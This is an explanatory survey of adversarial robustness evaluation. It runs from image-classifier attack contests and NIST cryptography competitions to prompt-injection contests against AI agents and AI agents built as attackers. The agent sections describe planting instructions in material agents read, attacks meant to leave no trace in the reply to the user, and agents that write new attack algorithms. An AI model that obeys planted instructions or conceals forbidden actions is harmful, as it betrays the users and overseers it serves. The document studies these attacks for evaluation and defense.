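Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, held a competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to attract both attackers and defenders. The organizers ran every submitted attack against every submitted defense (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). The final round had 107 defenses and 156 attacks, 65 of which tried to produce a particular wrong label. The organizers used 5,000 secret images and reduced any change to an image that exceeded the limit so that it fell within it. That rule would have caught the error in the first re-evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere".

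A defense's score was its average accuracy over all attacks. For *N* images *I*<sub>k</sub> with labels *y*<sub>k</sub>, and a set *A* of attacks, defense *d* scored

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\bigr] .$$

After the competition, the organizers also calculated each defense's accuracy under the single attack that hurt it most:

$$\text{worst}(d) = \min_{a\in A}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\bigr] .$$

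| Entry | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organizers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The 24th-placed defense would have won under the second formula. The official ranking averaged over attacks, a flaw it shared with DEEPSEC's. Many of the attacks were also weak, especially those designed to produce a particular label.

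Even the worst-case figures probably overstate how robust the defenses were, because attackers and defenders had the same deadline, October 1, 2017. Entrants could test their programs in three earlier rounds, but nobody could study a final defense and then design an attack for it. Attack programs had to work on unknown classifiers and had five seconds per image. The winning defense was a network trained to remove the noise that known attacks add. Kurakin and colleagues note that defenses that clean up images can work against attackers who don't know about them, but fail against those who do. They present the competition as less conclusive than a proof but more realistic than a test by the defense's own inventor.

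The following year's contest gave attackers more chance to respond. According to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Untargeted Attack Track* (2018), attacks competed against the five best defenses so far, which the organizers updated every two weeks. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues explain that attackers could see only each model's final decision, so they still had far less information than researchers usually assume they have.

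### The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed dropping the limit on image changes as well. A defense had to tell birds from bicycles, and could decline to answer when it was unsure. Attackers could submit any image that human judges agreed clearly showed one or the other. A single confident mistake would break the defense and win a small prize for the attacker who found it. The first defense to survive 90 days would win a large prize.

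These rules suit a security test well because they remove the artificial limit on pixel changes and count a single error as a failure instead of averaging it away. But the organizers first held a warm-up, a conventional benchmark with three fixed attacks, to make sure that entrants could at least stop those. In December 2019, a defense by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on all three. On their page for *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the organizers still say they are checking that entry and preparing to launch the contest itself. There is no sign that they ever held it, so the only known results are from the warm-up.

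### How cryptographers choose a standard

Cryptographers have run contests with fixed targets and open attacks for decades. In 1997, NIST asked for designs for a new Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It accepted 15 candidates in 1998, and researchers around the world, including the designers of rival candidates, published attacks on them. Several turned out to have serious weaknesses. NIST narrowed the field to five in 1999 and chose Rijndael in 2000. It used the same approach for SHA-3, a standard for computing digital fingerprints of files. It received 64 submissions in 2008 and chose Keccak in 2012.

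In 2016, NIST called for algorithms that would resist quantum computers. Late in the contest, researchers broke two candidates using ordinary computers. In early 2022, Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could break the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend. That summer, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, nearly five years after its submission. Even in cryptography, then, surviving open attack does not prove that a design is secure. The contest still served its purpose, because researchers found both weaknesses before NIST made either design a standard.

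The security field thus has its own tradition of standardized evaluation. NIST standardized what a candidate must do and how much security it must offer, and published each design in full, but left the choice of attack open. This suggests that a field can compare designs without subjecting them all to the same attacks, but it also shows that critics from the security tradition have no reason to object to common rules in themselves.

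The comparison with machine learning is imperfect, mainly because cryptographers hold designs to a stricter standard. They usually call a cipher broken if an attack is clearly faster than trying every key, even if the attack would still take longer than the age of the universe. By that standard, every classifier on RobustBench is already broken, so machine learning researchers need a score to compare degrees of failure. Cryptographers can also attack versions of a cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling to gauge the full version's safety margin, and neural networks have no close equivalent.

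Cryptography and machine learning also differ in how much time and attention attackers give a target. A cipher may stay in use for decades, which justifies years of study, whereas companies replace language models within months. The AES contest focused cryptographers on 15 designs, and its winner would protect much of the world's data. Few attackers have a similar reason to spend months on one of the many defenses that machine learning researchers publish.

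### Contests to hijack AI agents

Prize money can attract attackers quickly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Entrants tried to make AI agents break their rules, either by talking to them or by planting instructions in material the agents would read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that allowed only planted instructions. In most of its scenarios, an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply to the user.

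| | First contest | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Held | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attacks kept as a reusable test | 4,700 | 2,679 |

About 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest, but the models, scenarios and rules all changed, so the similar rates don't show that security stayed the same. The first contest's headline figure, an average success rate of 12.7%, counts successes per user session instead of per attempt.

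In the successor, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and, despite its low rate, succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate for every model, so a longer contest would probably have found more. However, attackers saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which real attackers seldom do.

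The scores also depend on who takes part. Dziemian and colleagues found groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. One person submitted every attack in the largest group, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, several models might have looked safer. The organizers tried to even out the effort by hiding the models' names and shuffling their order, and most models drew 130 to 160 attackers. Those attackers still differed greatly in skill, and could reuse on one model what they had learned on another. In the first contest, OpenAI's o3 was added late, which may have raised the success rate of attacks on it because attackers already knew what worked.

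A target can also look secure because nobody tried very hard to break it. Willison (2026) describes an informal challenge in which about 2,000 people emailed an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it leak a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed, but that is only about three attempts per person on average. Even so, the challenge cost the assistant's owner $500 in model fees and got the owner's Google account suspended.

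### Turning contest attacks into a reusable test

Contest organizers usually save some successful attacks and replay them on other models. Gray Swan built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from the first contest's attacks, filtering them with a stricter judge and keeping up to five for each pairing of model and scenario. The attacks worked in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, depending on the model, and ten attempts were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models, including two that had not been in the contest. Gray Swan planned to keep the benchmark private and renew it through later contests.

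Replaying the attacks from an open attack turns them into a fixed set, which allows quick comparisons with newer models but has the usual drawbacks. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the successor's 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the later Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model because the set includes attacks that entrants developed on the older one, but these make up at most 14% of the set, too few to explain the whole difference.

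Replaying attacks found mostly on weak models can make a strong model look almost invulnerable. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Only 44 attacks in the set came from entrants breaking Opus 4.5, but between 44% and 81% of these worked on each of the other models.

Outside researchers get the least useful attacks. Gray Swan published the test software but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. It gave each AI company the attacks on that company's own models, and gave the UK institute and CAISI the full data. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its own tests, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. By contrast, *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest against an email assistant whose organizers released the code and all 208,095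 distinct submissions from 839 participants. Anyone can study these submissions, including developers who want to train against them and criminals who want to reuse them.

Replaying attacks also shows that a single result can be unreliable. The organizers ran each attack only once per model, and some successful attacks failed when they reran them on the same model. Scoring can also be wrong. *CT0* (2026), which introduces a language model for cybersecurity, reuses contest attacks as a fixed test. In one scenario, the automatic check recorded a success even after the researchers had replaced the attack with neutral text, so the agent may have taken the forbidden action for some other reason.

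Gray Swan repeated the contest five more times between early 2026 and August to keep the test current, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that by the autumn, replayed contest attacks worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. It also describes new attacks, found by AI agents, that still worked on the most robust models tested.

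### AI agents as attackers

If AI agents could do the work of expert attackers, every new defense could get a custom attack. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how close they are. An agent receives the code of a defense for image classifiers, and optionally the paper that introduced it, and has to alter 1,000 images, changing each by no more than a set amount. The attack succeeds if the defense's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. A program can check this regardless of how the agent produced the images.

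The benchmark has 51 defenses in their original research code and 24 that Google had rewritten as exercises for students. In the first tests, in March 2025, the best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its progress through the 51 defenses shows where it got stuck:

1. It got 31 of them to run in the required form.
2. It obtained gradients for 22.
3. It made a single-step attack work on 13.
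4. It made a full multi-step attack work on 11, or about 21%.

Most of the agent's failures came in getting the code to run or computing a gradient, before it could properly attack the defense. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the student exercises but only 13% of the defenses in research code. By July, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defenses and that several agents together broke 37%, though these models are now old.

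Newer agents can also improve the attack methods themselves. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents more than 30 published attack algorithms for language models and a fixed computing budget, and had them write better ones. Against a version of MetaSecAlign, the best new algorithm succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method, although the agent had developed it on unrelated models. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known methods, and agents did much worse without the collection, so the result depended on years of published attacks by human researchers.

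*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* describes teams of agents that attack other agents and share notes on what they find. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, chose harmless goals for the attacks, such as an unrelated use of one of the agent's tools, to measure whether a model follows planted instructions at all. A model can't pass this test merely by recognizing that an action is dangerous. Every target became less resistant when a more capable model ran the attack, so a score from such a test means little without the name of the attacking model.

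### Would a standard AI attacker settle the dispute?

An AI attacker can follow a fixed procedure and still adapt. Testers can use the same agent, instructions and budget against every defense, and the agent can study each defense and design a new attack for it. *Claudini* argues that this should be the minimum requirement for testing a defense. Such a test would answer the objection that a standard attack can't adapt, and would be less uneven than human contests, where the result may depend on whether one gifted person takes part.

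Developers could still fit their defenses to the standard attacker by running it repeatedly during design and keeping whatever happened to stop it. A defense could also score well because its code is outdated, much as others have by masking gradients. In the first AutoAdvExBench tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have.

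The attackers that everyone can use may also be too weak. According to the DeepMind researchers, most teams withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse. They found only one open attacker for prompt injection that others could reproduce, and it rarely succeeded even against older models. *APEX* (2026), which introduces a defense for agents, reports trying the ready-made attacker AutoDojo in one setting and leaving it out of the results because it did little better than the original attacks. That was an honest reason, but if AutoDojo had been the official standard, the defense would have passed by withstanding the same weak attack.

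Organizers would also have to upgrade the attacker periodically and run each new version on the old defenses to keep scores comparable. In early 2025, an attack cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model, or about $40 to $280 for all 75 defenses. At these prices, researchers could repeatedly attack a whole field's defenses, which human volunteers have never managed.

But the code for the old defenses has to keep running. Carlini and colleagues had started with 211 papers that described different defenses and linked to code. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the defenses from only 46.
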